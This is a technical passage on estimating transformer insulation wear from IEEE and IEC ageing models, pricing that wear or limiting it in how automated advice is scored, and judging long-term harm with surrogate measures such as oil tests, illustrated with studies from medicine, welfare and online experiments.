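IEEE approved a new edition of the guide in September 2025 and published it in March 2026 (IEEE, 2026). It replaces the 2011 edition, and its main changes are to the steps that calculate hot-spot temperature from load. IEEE PES's *IEEE C57.91 Guide for Loading Mineral-Oil-Immersed Transformers and Step-Voltage Regulators*, written before the new edition was published, described a major revision that included the primary thermal model.

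Tim Raymond of the Electric Power Research Institute explained at a meeting covered in IEEE's *Insulation Life Subcommittee* (2021) that oil in the narrow ducts inside a winding heats up faster than the rest of the oil, so the hot-spot temperature rises faster than the former main method predicts. The worked example uses equations of that older type, so its temperatures are probably somewhat too low early in the evening. Raymond also said that overload figures weren't changing much in practice.

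Other engineers worried that the newer method needs more inputs. Jason Varnell of the testing company Doble Engineering feared that manufacturers might choose different values to get more favourable results. The IEEE has made the new edition's code open source, so an owner can at least rerun a manufacturer's calculation with other inputs.

The revision appears to have left the ageing equation unchanged. At a drafting meeting in August 2022, Luiz Cheim of Hitachi Energy asked whether it was time to update a model that had been in place since the 1940s. According to the minutes in IEEE's *Insulation Life Subcommittee* (2022), the reply was that the group had no time to do so in this revision, and the chair suggested a separate project afterwards. In October the chair gave a similar answer about adding moisture and oxygen.

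Nothing in these discussions suggests a new reference life either. But one member, Oleg Roizman, wanted to drop the term "life expectancy" and tidy up several related ones, so the definitions may have changed. For a real transformer, an engineer should take both the equation and the reference life from the published 2025 edition.

The IEEE's Power and Energy Society promotes the guide partly as a way to get more capacity out of existing transformers while replacements are slow to arrive. This gives owners a good reason to do the calculation, but they will also be relying on it to run their transformers harder.

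### When the hot spot is wrong by a few degrees

Few transformers have a thermometer exactly at the hottest point. Manufacturers can build fibre-optic probes into the windings, but Ajith Varghese of the manufacturer Prolec GE said in IEEE's *Insulation Life Subcommittee* (2025) that their readings can differ by 5 to 10 °C depending on where the probes sit. Smaller errors come from the factory tests that supply *A* and *B*. To find how hot a winding was, testers switch it off, measure its resistance as it cools and work backwards. How they work backwards can change the result by one to three degrees, according to IEEE's *Insulation Life Subcommittee* (2022).

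The ageing factor is exponential, so such errors matter a great deal. The next table repeats the 100 °C and 130 °C example for a true hot spot that differs from the calculated one by the same amount all day.

| True hot spot compared with calculated | Life without hot evenings | Life with hot evenings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C cooler | 178 years | 38 years | 4.7 |
| 5 °C cooler | 101 years | 23 years | 4.4 |
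| As calculated | 59 years | 14 years | 4.2 |
| 5 °C hotter | 34 years | 9 years | 3.9 |
| 10 °C hotter | 21 years | 6 years | 3.7 |

An error well within the range that Varghese described changes the calculated life from 14 years to 9 or 23, but it barely affects the ratio in the last column. The calculation is therefore much better for comparing two recommendations for the same transformer than for predicting when the transformer will fail, and an evaluator of advice mostly needs the comparison.

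The ratio is less stable if only the evening temperature is wrong, as it could be if the model handles sudden changes of load badly. With an error of up to five degrees in either direction, the life with hot evenings ranges from about 10 to 20 years, while the life without them stays at 59.

Panagi and colleagues used the calculation to compare two ways of running a simulated neighbourhood network with electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels. Their coordinated schedule reduced the transformer's calculated ageing by 41%. The scheduling program was designed to minimise energy losses and wasted solar power, with no instruction to protect the transformer, and the researchers calculated the ageing separately. An evaluator can likewise calculate the wear that an adviser's recommendations would cause, even if the adviser ignores wear.

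### What the equation leaves out

The ageing equation's only input is temperature, but water and oxygen also degrade the paper. The IEC guide of 2005 estimates from laboratory work that ordinary paper at 98 °C lasts 15 years when dry and without air, but only 0.8 years with air and 2% moisture. By the six-degree rule, that is like running the dry paper about 25 degrees hotter. At the same temperature, air and moisture reduce the life of upgraded paper only from 18 years to 12. Prevost (2025), in *Transformer Insulation Through the Years*, points to an annex in the IEC's 2018 edition that takes both oxygen and water into account, so an owner who knows the moisture level can include it in the calculation.

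A second danger, gas bubbles, doesn't accumulate over time. Moisture in hot paper can turn to vapour, and a bubble in the wrong place lets the voltage break through. For insulation with about 2% moisture, the IEC guide puts the threshold at a hot spot of roughly 140 °C, and wetter insulation forms bubbles at lower temperatures. The invented transformer reaches 137 °C. That three-degree margin is smaller than the likely error in the hot-spot temperature, so the four-hour plan also carries some risk of failure on the first evening. The threshold is uncertain too. Roizman told the IEEE group in 2021 that correcting the old guide's bubble formula would shift its result by 10 degrees at 2% moisture.

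The ageing equation does not account for this point and continues smoothly past it. A table in *Fuzzy logic applied to the diagnosis of technical conditions of distribution transformers* goes up to 200 °C, where the factor is 1,723. At such temperatures, the owner has more serious problems than the number of equivalent hours.

The equation also leaves out short circuits, which affect when weakened paper fails. Two transformers with identical wear can fail ten years apart because a tree fell on a line near one of them.

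The IEC guide warns that heavy loading can also make the transformer's gaskets brittle and raise the resistance of the contacts in its tap-changer, the switch that adjusts the voltage. In severe cases, those contacts heat up, which raises their resistance further, until they fail. Large transformers are generally more vulnerable to overloading than small ones, and their hot spots are harder to locate.

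Some units also leave the factory with defects. In a proposal in IEEE's *Insulation Life Subcommittee* (2023), Lance Lewand of Doble Engineering writes that the condition of the paper insulation really determines a transformer's life, though a developing fault can end it early. A manufacturing fault could destroy a transformer whose calculated loss of life is 10%. A calculated loss of 100% means that the paper has probably lost most of the strength it would need in a bad short circuit, not that the transformer is about to fail.

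### Checking the calculation against real paper

The equation is based largely on laboratory tests in which researchers seal paper and oil in a tube, heat it and measure how quickly the paper weakens. They use high temperatures because the tests would otherwise take decades. One set of tests in the IEC guide ran for up to about 4,000 hours at 150 °C. That corresponds to about 53 years at 100 °C under the IEEE equation, but only if the equation holds across the whole 50-degree range.

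An engineer can check the equation more directly by cutting samples of paper from the windings of a scrapped transformer and measuring the *degree of polymerisation*, the average number of sugar units in each cellulose chain, which falls as the paper ages. If the owner kept good records of load and temperature, the engineer can then compare the measurement with the equation's prediction.

This test is difficult because the owner may have no hourly load records from the transformer's early decades, so a mismatch could come from the equation or from a wrong guess about the load. The engineer also has to sample the right place, since paper from a cool part of the winding can be sound while paper near the hot spot is brittle. Roizman also pointed out that owners normally retire transformers before the end of their lives. Engineers can therefore measure how far the paper in a retired unit had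 aged, but not how much longer it would have lasted.

Engineers were still working out common rules for this evidence in 2025. In 2023 Lewand proposed a guide to testing aged paper, including where to take samples. The IEEE's insulation subcommittee agreed in March 2025 to seek approval for the project, whose scope includes estimates of paper life and case studies. Until more such comparisons exist, an evaluator should treat a large calculated difference between two recommendations as strong evidence and a small one as weak.

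### Wear in other equipment

Adding up equivalent hours works for transformer paper because the paper wears out mainly from heat over time. Other equipment wears out differently, and four other models cover many of the cases an adviser might affect.

*Miner's rule* is for metal fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated loading causes. Engineers find from tests how many cycles *N* a part survives at each size of load, count the cycles *n* it has actually been through, and add up the fractions:

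*D* = *n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + …

Engineers using Miner's rule add up the fractions of a part's life used by each type of load and expect failure when the total, *D*, reaches about 1. Suppose a turbine part survives 10,000 gentle starts or 500 fast ones. After 2,000 gentle starts and 200 fast ones, *D* is 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.6. If an adviser recommends fast starts to save fuel, each one uses 20 times as much of the part's life as a gentle start. The method for insulation is similar, but uses hours at each temperature instead of cycles. Miner's rule ignores the order of the loads, which is a weakness because one heavy load can start a crack that many light ones then extend.

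A *Weibull model* suits an owner who has many similar units and knows when they failed but has no measurements of their condition. It gives the failure rate at age *t* as

(*k*/λ) × (*t*/λ)^(*k*−1)

where λ sets the timescale and *k* the pattern. If *k* is below 1, failures are most common early on, as with manufacturing faults. If *k* is exactly 1, age makes no difference. If *k* is 3, doubling the age quadruples the failure rate, which is typical of wear. In its basic form the model treats a rested transformer and an overloaded one of the same age as identical, so it is no use for judging an evening's advice. An analyst can improve it by replacing calendar age with accumulated equivalent hours.

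*Gamma* and *Wiener processes* suit equipment whose wear is measured repeatedly. Both treat wear as partly random and count the equipment as failed when the measurement crosses a threshold, which gives a range of likely failure dates. In a gamma process the damage can only grow, so it suits damage that cannot reverse, such as corrosion, worn brake pads and the broken chains in insulating paper. A Wiener process combines a steady drift with random movements in either direction, so it suits a battery whose measured capacity recovers a little after a rest. If a battery loses an average of 2% of its capacity a year and its owner replaces it at a loss of 20%, the expected time to replacement is ten years, and larger random movements widen the range around that figure.

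For raising the relay's threshold or selling the spare transformer, all of these models give a loss of life of zero.

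## Putting the cost of wear into the score

A calculated loss of insulation life matters only if it changes which recommendation scores best. An evaluator can include it in the score on the day of the advice in two ways. One is to set a price for each hour of insulation life that the advice uses and subtract the total from the benefit. The other is to set a limit, such as a maximum loss of life per year, and reject any advice that exceeds it, however much money it saves.

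### What a hot evening costs

The transformer in the earlier example runs at 100 °C except for four hours a day at 130 °C. If a replacement costs $5 million and lasts 180,000 equivalent hours, wear costs $27.78 per equivalent hour. A day with a hot evening uses 34.9 equivalent hours and a normal day uses 8.4, so the hot evening adds 26.5 hours of wear, which cost $737. If each hot evening saves $600 in generation, the advice loses $137 a day, although counting only the electricity bill would show a gain of $600.

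This treats a dollar due in 14 years as equal to a dollar today. Owners usually *discount* later costs, meaning that they count them for less, because money they keep now can earn interest in the meantime. One way to do this is to ask how much the owner would have to put aside every day to have $5 million when the transformer wears out. For a life of *T* years and an annual interest rate *i*, the amount is

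5,000,000 × δ / [365 × (e^(δ*T*) − 1)], where δ = ln(1 + *i*)

At 5%, the owner must put aside $674 a day with hot evenings (*T* = 14.1) and $40 a day without them (*T* = 58.7), so the advice costs $634 a day.

| Interest rate | Daily cost, planned replacement | Daily cost, failure without warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $737 | $1,474 |
| 5% | $634 | $1,268 |
| 8% | $525 | $1,051 |

With a planned replacement, the advice produces a slight net loss at a discount rate of 5%, breaks even just under 6% and produces a net gain at 8%. The wear is the same at every rate, so someone who wants the advice to pass only has to argue for a higher rate.

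The last column adds the cost of having no replacement ready. Suppose covering for the lost transformer costs $5,000 a day. Over the average American wait of 128 weeks, that is about $4.5 million. If the outage itself costs another $500,000, the failure costs $10 million and the advice loses at all three rates. This added cost depends on who loses power. *Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Siemens that an hour of unplanned downtime costs about $36,000 in consumer goods and $2.3 million in the car industry. *Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers* (Wheeler, Chevalier and Pandey, 2025) assumes that the failure of a small neighbourhood transformer in Vermont costs ten times as much as a planned upgrade.

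The interest rate should also be net of price rises. If transformer prices and the evening saving both rise by 3% a year, a rate of 8% works like one of 4.9%, and the advice loses money again. Power transformer prices rose 77% between 2019 and 2025, or about 10% a year, which is higher than any rate in the table. The case for discounting is about money and doesn't imply that an injury in 14 years matters half as much as one today, so a limit is a better way to handle harm to people.

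Another weakness of a fixed price per hour is that the cost of a hot evening depends on the transformer's age. One hot evening uses up just over three days of normal life, which brings the next replacement forward by the same amount. At 5%, paying $5 million three days early costs about $2,100 in interest. In today's money, that is $120 if the replacement was 59 years away, but nearly $800 if it was 20 years away. Gaining $600 therefore easily justifies a single hot evening on a new transformer, but not on an older one. Each hot evening also makes the next one slightly more expensive.

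### Charging cars with and without a price on wear

Andrianesis and Caramanis (2018), in *Introducing Transformer Degradation in Distribution Locational Marginal Prices*, tested such a price in a simulation of a real local network in Holyoke, Massachusetts. They charged $0.02 for each equivalent hour of a small 30 kVA transformer's life, or $3,600 over 180,000 hours. With six electric cars to charge, the cheapest schedule that ignored wear used 124 hours of life in a day at one transformer and 187 at another. Including the price reduced these to 25 and 20 hours. The network's energy costs rose by 68 cents a day, while the cost of wear fell by $5.31. With only three cars, the two schedules were almost identical because neither loaded the transformers heavily enough for the price to matter.

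The price also has to include the ageing that happens after the load has gone, while the transformer is still hot. *Distribution Network Marginal Costs* (Andrianesis and Caramanis, 2019) includes this later ageing in the charge for each hour's load. Kockott and colleagues calculated that after three hours at 150% of its rating, a fully loaded transformer needs more than 15 hours to return to its earlier temperature. The $737 above is too low because it was calculated as if the hot spot cooled at once.

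Protecting the transformer can leave customers with less electricity. *Deadline-Aware Electric Vehicles Charging with Distribution Transformer Overload Mitigation* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 100 kW transformer serving between 8 and 35 cars, each with its own departure time. The score penalised both ageing and any energy a car still lacked when it left, and a hard limit kept the load below 120 kW. Including the ageing penalty reduced ageing in all four scenarios, from light use to severe congestion. When Reddy made the penalty rise more steeply with load, calculated ageing fell further but more charging demand went unmet, particularly in the two most crowded scenarios. An evaluator who measured only transformer ageing would have called this an improvement and missed the drivers who left with less charge than they needed.

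Reddy's measure of ageing is crude. It divides the load by the rating, raises the result to a power (2 in the main case), and leaves out temperature. When the load is below the rating, a higher power gives a lower value for the same load, so part of the fall in ageing may come from the measure itself.

### Why a price may miss the target

A price on wear sets how wear trades against money without fixing how much wear there will be. In the invented case, the adviser breaks even at $22.61 per equivalent hour. At any lower price it recommends a hot evening every day, and the transformer lasts 14 years. At any higher price it never recommends one, and the transformer lasts 59 years, so if all evenings are alike, no price gives a life of 30 years.

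Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien make a similar argument about training neural networks in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025). In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then stated the 70% limit directly and let the training process raise the penalty when the average was below the limit and lower it when the average was above. This reached the target with 15 of 20 settings. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked, but each attempt requires training the model again.

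The same method works for a transformer. An owner who wants it to last 30 years can allow 6,000 equivalent hours of wear a year. Normal running takes about 3,065, which leaves room for 110 hot evenings. Some evenings save more than others, so the adviser should run the transformer hot on the 110 that save the most. The smallest of those savings is then the effective price of wear. An owner who can't predict this price can start with a guess, raise it when wear runs ahead of the allowance and lower it when wear falls behind.

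Ramirez and colleagues recommend using penalties for preferences and limits for requirements. Ordinary wear on a transformer mostly costs money, so a monetary penalty suits it. A hot spot close to the temperature at which gas bubbles form needs a limit, because it could destroy the transformer that evening.

### Six bearings and one repair crew

Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, compared the two approaches at Hitachi's industrial AI laboratory. They simulated six machine bearings, based on records of real bearings run until they failed, and one crew that could service one bearing at a time. Each working bearing cost 1 per time step and each service cost 25. The penalty for a failure ranged from 100 to 10,000.

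A planning program searched 20 steps ahead and rejected any plan that included a failure. It had no failures and a total cost of 49,176, whatever the penalty for a failure. Two reinforcement learning methods, DQN and PPO, learned by trial and error to minimise total cost, which included the penalty for each failure. Even with a penalty of 10,000, DQN averaged 5.7 failures and PPO 1.2. Lee and colleagues point out that the planner's lack of failures follows from the rule they imposed, so it doesn't show that planning is better in general.

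The costs in the study suggest two different reasons for the failures. A failed bearing costs nothing to run, and the score gives no value to the work it would have done. Letting all six fail incurs 7,534 in running costs plus six penalties. With a penalty of 5,000, the total is 37,534, well below the planner's 49,176. DQN found this solution, so the fault was in what the score rewarded. With a penalty of 10,000, letting all six fail costs 67,534 and the planner's schedule is clearly cheaper, but DQN still let nearly every bearing fail.

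Lee and colleagues suspect discounting. Both methods gave each step 99% of the weight of the one before, so a penalty 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its size, and even the shortest-lived bearing lasted 515 steps. Discounting can't be the whole explanation, because DQN could have waited until a bearing was nearly worn out, when the penalty was only a few steps away. Raising the weight to 99.9% made little difference. Lee and colleagues call the explanation a plausible heuristic and list other possible causes in the training.

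Limits can also be expensive. A simple rule that sent the crew to any bearing with less than a quarter of its life left also prevented every failure, but it cost 231,336, nearly five times as much as the planner. Lee and colleagues also tried requiring the learning methods to choose a service whenever any working bearing was below that level. Failures fell, but most versions still had some because the rule didn't specify which bearing to service.

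### The case for using more of the life

An owner who scraps a transformer while its paper insulation is still sound wastes the remaining life they paid for. Moradi and colleagues note that organisations often replace parts that still work, which uses materials and energy and creates avoidable waste. They propose replacing a part when its wear comes within a safety margin of the point of failure, and setting that margin from sensor data on how fast the part is wearing. A single cautious limit for every part would retire the slow-wearing ones too early.

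Fixed ratings waste capacity in a similar way, because they assume hot weather. *Benefits of Dynamic Thermal Rating for Distribution Transformers Under Accelerated Load Growth* (Wang, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) simulated an urban network with 615 small transformers and load growing by 5% a year. The utility would normally replace a transformer once its peak load reached 100% of its rating, but adjusting the ratings for cool weather raised that threshold to 120%. Over 15 years, this avoided 155 replacements and saved about $2.3 million, or 56% of the cost of upgrades.

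The loading model behind the adjustment is meant to keep life expectancy about the same, so this saving doesn't necessarily come from extra wear. But the 120% figure is suitable only for winter peaks in cold regions. Wang and colleagues didn't include the cost of adopting the new ratings, and some of the 155 replacements may happen after year 15 instead.

The 180,000-hour life may also be too short. Wheeler and colleagues note that transformers often last far longer than the nominal 20.5 years, and they use a failure curve based on Australian transformers. On that curve, only about 0.3% have failed after 20.5 years of ageing at the reference rate, and the average life is about 101 years. If this applied to the invented transformer, the undiscounted cost of a hot evening would fall from $737 to about $150, and the advice would easily pay for itself. However, the curve is based on calendar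 age, and they apply it to ageing calculated from temperature. A lightly loaded transformer can be 60 years old with very little thermal ageing, so the curve probably makes hot transformers look safer than they are.

### Life that utilities already agree to spend

Utilities accept extra wear when the alternative is a blackout. ISO New England's *Procedures for Determining and Implementing Transmission Facility Ratings in New England*, which the region's grid operator revised in February 2025, define a normal rating as the most that equipment can carry indefinitely without shortening its life. Emergency ratings may shorten the equipment's life, and operators can use them only in unscheduled emergencies and for a limited time, such as 15 minutes or four hours. The Drastic Action Limit is higher still. It is the current that would bring equipment to its emergency temperature in five minutes,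 and operators must act immediately if the current reaches it.

Where heat gradually weakens the metal in equipment, the same rules allow for 500 hours at the longer emergency ratings and 20 hours at the 15-minute rating over a 30-year life. These allowances aren't for transformer paper, but they indicate how rare emergencies are supposed to be. Following advice to run equipment hot for four hours on 120 evenings a year would use 480 hours, almost the whole 30-year allowance, in the first year.

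Kockott and colleagues calculated that running a transformer for three hours at 150% of its rating, in air at 30 °C, uses 3,888 minutes of its life, or 0.037% of a 20-year total. At $27.78 per hour of life, that is $1,800, a small cost if it prevents a blackout. They suggest disconnecting the transformer after about three hours at that load, or after 72 minutes in hot weather, so that one overload never uses much more than 3,800 minutes of life in air up to 50 °C.

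The 1995 IEEE loading guide also allowed for routine overloads. According to the *Bay control REC670 2.2 IEC Application manual*, the guide listed planned, repeated loading above the rating alongside two kinds of emergency loading, and classed all three as sacrificing life expectancy. The invented adviser's routine could therefore be legitimate if the owner knows about the sacrifice and has agreed to it.

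### Signs that the price is wrong

If the adviser's recommendations always go right up to the limit, such as a hot spot that reaches 139 °C every evening under a limit of 140 °C, the score probably penalizes wear below the limit little or not at all. An evaluator can check by doubling the penalty for wear and rerunning the adviser on the same evenings. If the recommendations don't change, the penalty may be far too low, or the score may not include the wear calculation at all. DQN's behaviour stayed the same as the penalty for a failure rose from 100 to 5,000.

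Ramirez and colleagues observe that when an automatically adjusted penalty never stops growing, the limit is often impossible to meet. If the penalty on a substation's wear kept rising without reducing the wear, that would suggest that the load has outgrown the equipment and that the owner needs another transformer, because no adviser could find a schedule that keeps wear within the limit.

The price of wear can also be set too high. If the owner keeps scrapping transformers whose paper insulation is still strong, or pays for expensive generation on cold evenings when the calculated wear is tiny, the adviser is preserving transformer life that nobody will use. The evaluator should also check equipment whose wear is not in the score, because an adviser charged for wear on one transformer may move the load to an older, uncharged one nearby.

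## Choosing early signs that stand in for the late outcome

A transformer's calculated loss of life leaves out some kinds of damage, such as loose windings. The owner can also test the transformer and use the result as a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of an outcome that arrives late. Cancer researchers do something similar when they judge a treatment by whether tumours shrink, without waiting to see how long patients live.

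It isn't enough for a surrogate to predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition: among cases with the same surrogate value, knowing who received the treatment must not improve the prediction. With *W* for the treatment (here, following the advice), *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the late outcome, the condition is

P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Suppose two transformers of the same type get the same result on a test of their insulating paper, but only one operator followed the advice. If the test meets the condition, both transformers are equally likely to fail in the next ten years. If the one whose operator followed the advice is more likely to fail, the advice does some of its harm in a way the test doesn't measure. Checking this requires the late outcome, which the evaluator doesn't have yet, so in a new case the condition is always partly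 an assumption.

### Fewer extra heartbeats and more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and people with many of these are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It first gave patients the drugs, then compared drug with placebo only in those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats, in every patient before the comparison began.

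The investigators stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

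The harm would not have shown up in several other early signs either, because the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal events.

When the trial ended, nobody knew how the drugs had killed people. The extra beats may have been a symptom of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, which would explain why suppressing them didn't help, but not why more people died. The drugs must also have done harm that didn't show up in the count of extra beats.

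### Building a surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely captures every way a treatment can affect the late outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of that outcome, using two datasets. The experimental dataset records who received the treatment and their early measurements, but not the late outcome, which hasn't happened yet. The observational dataset records the same early measurements and the late outcome for older cases, and doesn't need to record who was treated.

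1. In the older cases, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and from any background facts, such as a transformer's age and design.
2. Apply the model to every case in the experiment. Each case's predicted outcome is its *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group. The difference is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

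With one measurement, a simple linear model and random assignment, the estimate is

effect = γ × (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

where *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the average measurements with and without the treatment, and γ is how much the late outcome changes in the older cases for each unit of the measurement.

The method depends on three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable at the start, which random assignment provides for. The early measurements must together meet Prentice's condition. And a given set of early measurements must predict the same late outcome in both datasets, which might not be true if the older cases were transformers with a different kind of paper.

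The standard method is also poorly suited to repeated advice, because it leaves out the direct effects of any treatment that continues after the prediction begins (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*). Applied to the substation after one winter, it would estimate the harm of following the advice for that winter and then stopping. Huang and colleagues instead forecast the early measurements one period at a time, with the treatment still in place. In two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this reduced the error by about 60% on average compared with two simpler forecasts.

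### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A trial in Riverside County had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed them for 36 quarters, or nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them. Their older cases were 13,725 people from three other Californian sites, whose treatment status they ignored.

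Over the nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with the simpler approach of assuming that the early effect would last.

| Quarters of data used | Early effect, assumed to last | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

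With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's real effect, while the simpler approach gave an estimate nearly twice the real effect because the programme's benefit faded.

Athey and colleagues also used the hidden data to check the assumptions. Prentice's condition clearly failed with one quarter of measurements but looked reasonable with six quarters, because being in the programme then added almost nothing to the prediction. The estimate came out well even though the other sites weren't fully comparable with Riverside, where people with the same early record went on to do slightly worse.

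The estimate was also easier to get right because the outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, and the first six were already known. A transformer owner doesn't have this advantage, because an oil test is not part of a failure. The estimate also depended heavily on its assumptions. Without Prentice's condition, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

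### Nine development trials and 200 Netflix experiments

The index did less well in a broader test. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine randomised trials in poorer countries with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years later. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. On average, the estimates were little more than half the true effect. They think the main reason is that the early measurements missed some of the ways the treatments worked. The standard errors were also about half those of the real long-term results, which made the estimates look more certain.

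They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, which is cautious when judging a benefit but risky when judging a harm. If the same shortfall applied to advice that wears out transformers, that advice would look about half as damaging as it is.

Old records can also mislead because of what people did after taking the early measurements. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes cases in which an early success attracted further investment. The index then counts the gains from that investment as results of the early success, and so predicts too large an effect. Transformer records could have the opposite problem. If owners usually reduce the load after a bad oil test, few of those transformers will fail, and bad tests will look less serious than they are.

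Netflix's experiments gave more encouraging results. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate index based on 14 days of data to predict the 63-day results for 1,098 versions of the company's recommendation system. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, although agreement is easier when most changes make no clear difference. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% had a clear benefit at 63 days. It would have missed 35% of the beneficial changes but approved none that turned out to be clearly harmful.

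However, two months is a short wait, and the outcome again included the 14 days. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. But when Facebook removed some of its checks on the quality of posts for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years.

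The experts also mentioned that companies quickly stop experiments that are going badly, so they have many long records of changes that looked good early on and few of changes that looked bad. An index can therefore have a good overall record with little evidence that it measures harm accurately.

### What oil and paper tests reveal

Most transformer owners rely on oil samples because they can take one without opening the tank. In *The Condition of Solid Transformer Insulation at End-of-Life*, Krause, de Pablo and colleagues surveyed 44 utilities and found that over 93% use oil tests to decide when to retire a transformer. Owners usually sample once a year, so a transformer can run hot in the evenings for a whole winter before the next sample.

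The most direct measure of ageing is the degree of polymerisation (DP), or average chain length, of the paper's cellulose. Adekunle, Oparanti and colleagues (2025), in *Degradation Mechanisms of Cellulose-Based Transformer Insulation*, give typical values of 1,200 for new paper and about 200 at the end of its life. The average number of breaks in each original chain is

breaks = 1200/DP − 1

This gives one break at a DP of 600, two at 400 and five at 200. If the paper breaks down at a steady rate, it reaches 600 after a fifth of its life. By this measure, 60% of its life remains at a DP of 400, even though that value looks alarming.

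The same formula shows how small one winter's damage can be. In the earlier example, 120 hot evenings use about 1.3% of the life of upgraded paper. If half the paper's life is already gone, this lowers the DP at the hot spot from about 343 to 337, a change a test could easily miss. The wear calculation can predict the same loss before the first hot evening.

| Sign | What it reveals | How early | What it misses |
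|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved gases | Overheating and electrical faults in the oil or paper | Usually soon after a fault begins | Loose windings, and much of the slow ageing |
| Furfural, a furan compound | Average ageing of ordinary paper | After ageing is under way | Small hot zones, upgraded paper, and ageing before an oil treatment |
| Methanol | Broken cellulose chains in ordinary or upgraded paper | From early in the paper's life | Ageing before an oil treatment |
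| Moisture | Faster ageing and a higher risk of gas bubbles | Often before serious damage | Where the water is, and ageing in dry paper |
| Paper strength or DP | The state of the sampled paper | At any age, if someone can reach the paper | Weaker paper elsewhere, and loose windings |

Furfural is a by-product of ageing paper that dissolves in the oil, and 77% of the utilities in the survey use it to estimate the degree of polymerisation (DP) of the weakest paper. *Methods for Direct and Indirect Condition Assessment of Insulating Paper in Transformers* (Muenster, Lainck and Werle, 2026) compares such estimates with paper from 30 dismantled transformers in Germany. Furfural matched the average DP well but was less reliable for the lowest DP, which matters because the weakest paper is the most likely to fail first. If 2% of the paper has a DP of 200 and the rest has 800, the average is still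 788.

Methanol forms when cellulose chains break. *Ageing assessment of transformer paper insulation* reports laboratory tests with two newer types of insulating liquid, in which methanol rose in step with ageing until the insulation's degree of polymerisation (DP) fell to 400. Until then, the oil contained more methanol than furfural. Evidence from working transformers is less clear. Muenster and colleagues, who had 846 methanol and ethanol measurements from the German grid, found no definite pattern when they compared methanol with furfural.

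Moisture can give a very early warning, as it did at North Hyde. Adekunle and colleagues explain that ageing paper gets wetter because breaking a cellulose bond with water uses one water molecule and eventually releases three. Readings are hard to compare, though, because warm paper gives up water to the oil. Warming a transformer from 20 °C to 90 °C can raise the moisture in its oil almost sixteenfold, while furfural only doubles. Moisture may therefore rise between two samples only because the second was taken on a hotter day.

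Testing the paper itself avoids these problems, but it normally requires opening the tank, and even then the hot spot can't be reached. The result may also be inconclusive. Krause and colleagues note that some transformers have kept working with a DP below 150, and that nobody knows exactly how DP relates to the strength a winding needs in a short circuit.

None of these tests measures how tightly the windings are held in place. Short circuits, moisture and ageing can loosen them, and loose windings withstand only a fraction of the current they were designed for. According to Krause and colleagues, no commercial system monitors this clamping force while a large transformer is running.

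### An adviser whose harm bypasses the test

In another invented case, 100 substations follow a new adviser and 100 similar ones carry on as before. The adviser spreads the evening load more evenly, which keeps the transformers' paper insulation cooler. It also tells operators to reconnect a line immediately after a short circuit, without waiting for a crew to inspect it. Most short circuits clear by themselves, so this usually restores power sooner. But if the fault is still there, reconnecting the line sends a second surge through the transformer.

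The owner uses furfural as the only surrogate. In old records, each extra milligram per litre goes with 4 percentage points more failures over the next ten years. After two years, furfural averages 0.5 milligrams per litre less at the substations that follow the adviser, so the estimated effect is

4 × (−0.5) = −2 percentage points

But the extra surges have also loosened the windings, which adds 5 percentage points to the failure rate without affecting furfural. The true effect is −2 + 5 = 3 points, so three more of the 100 transformers fail, instead of the two fewer the owner expected.

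Sampling the oil more often would make the estimate of −2 more precise but no closer to +3. To correct the estimate, the owner needs both a measurement on the other route, such as the number and size of the surges, and old records that show how surges affect failures.

### What happens when the sign becomes a target

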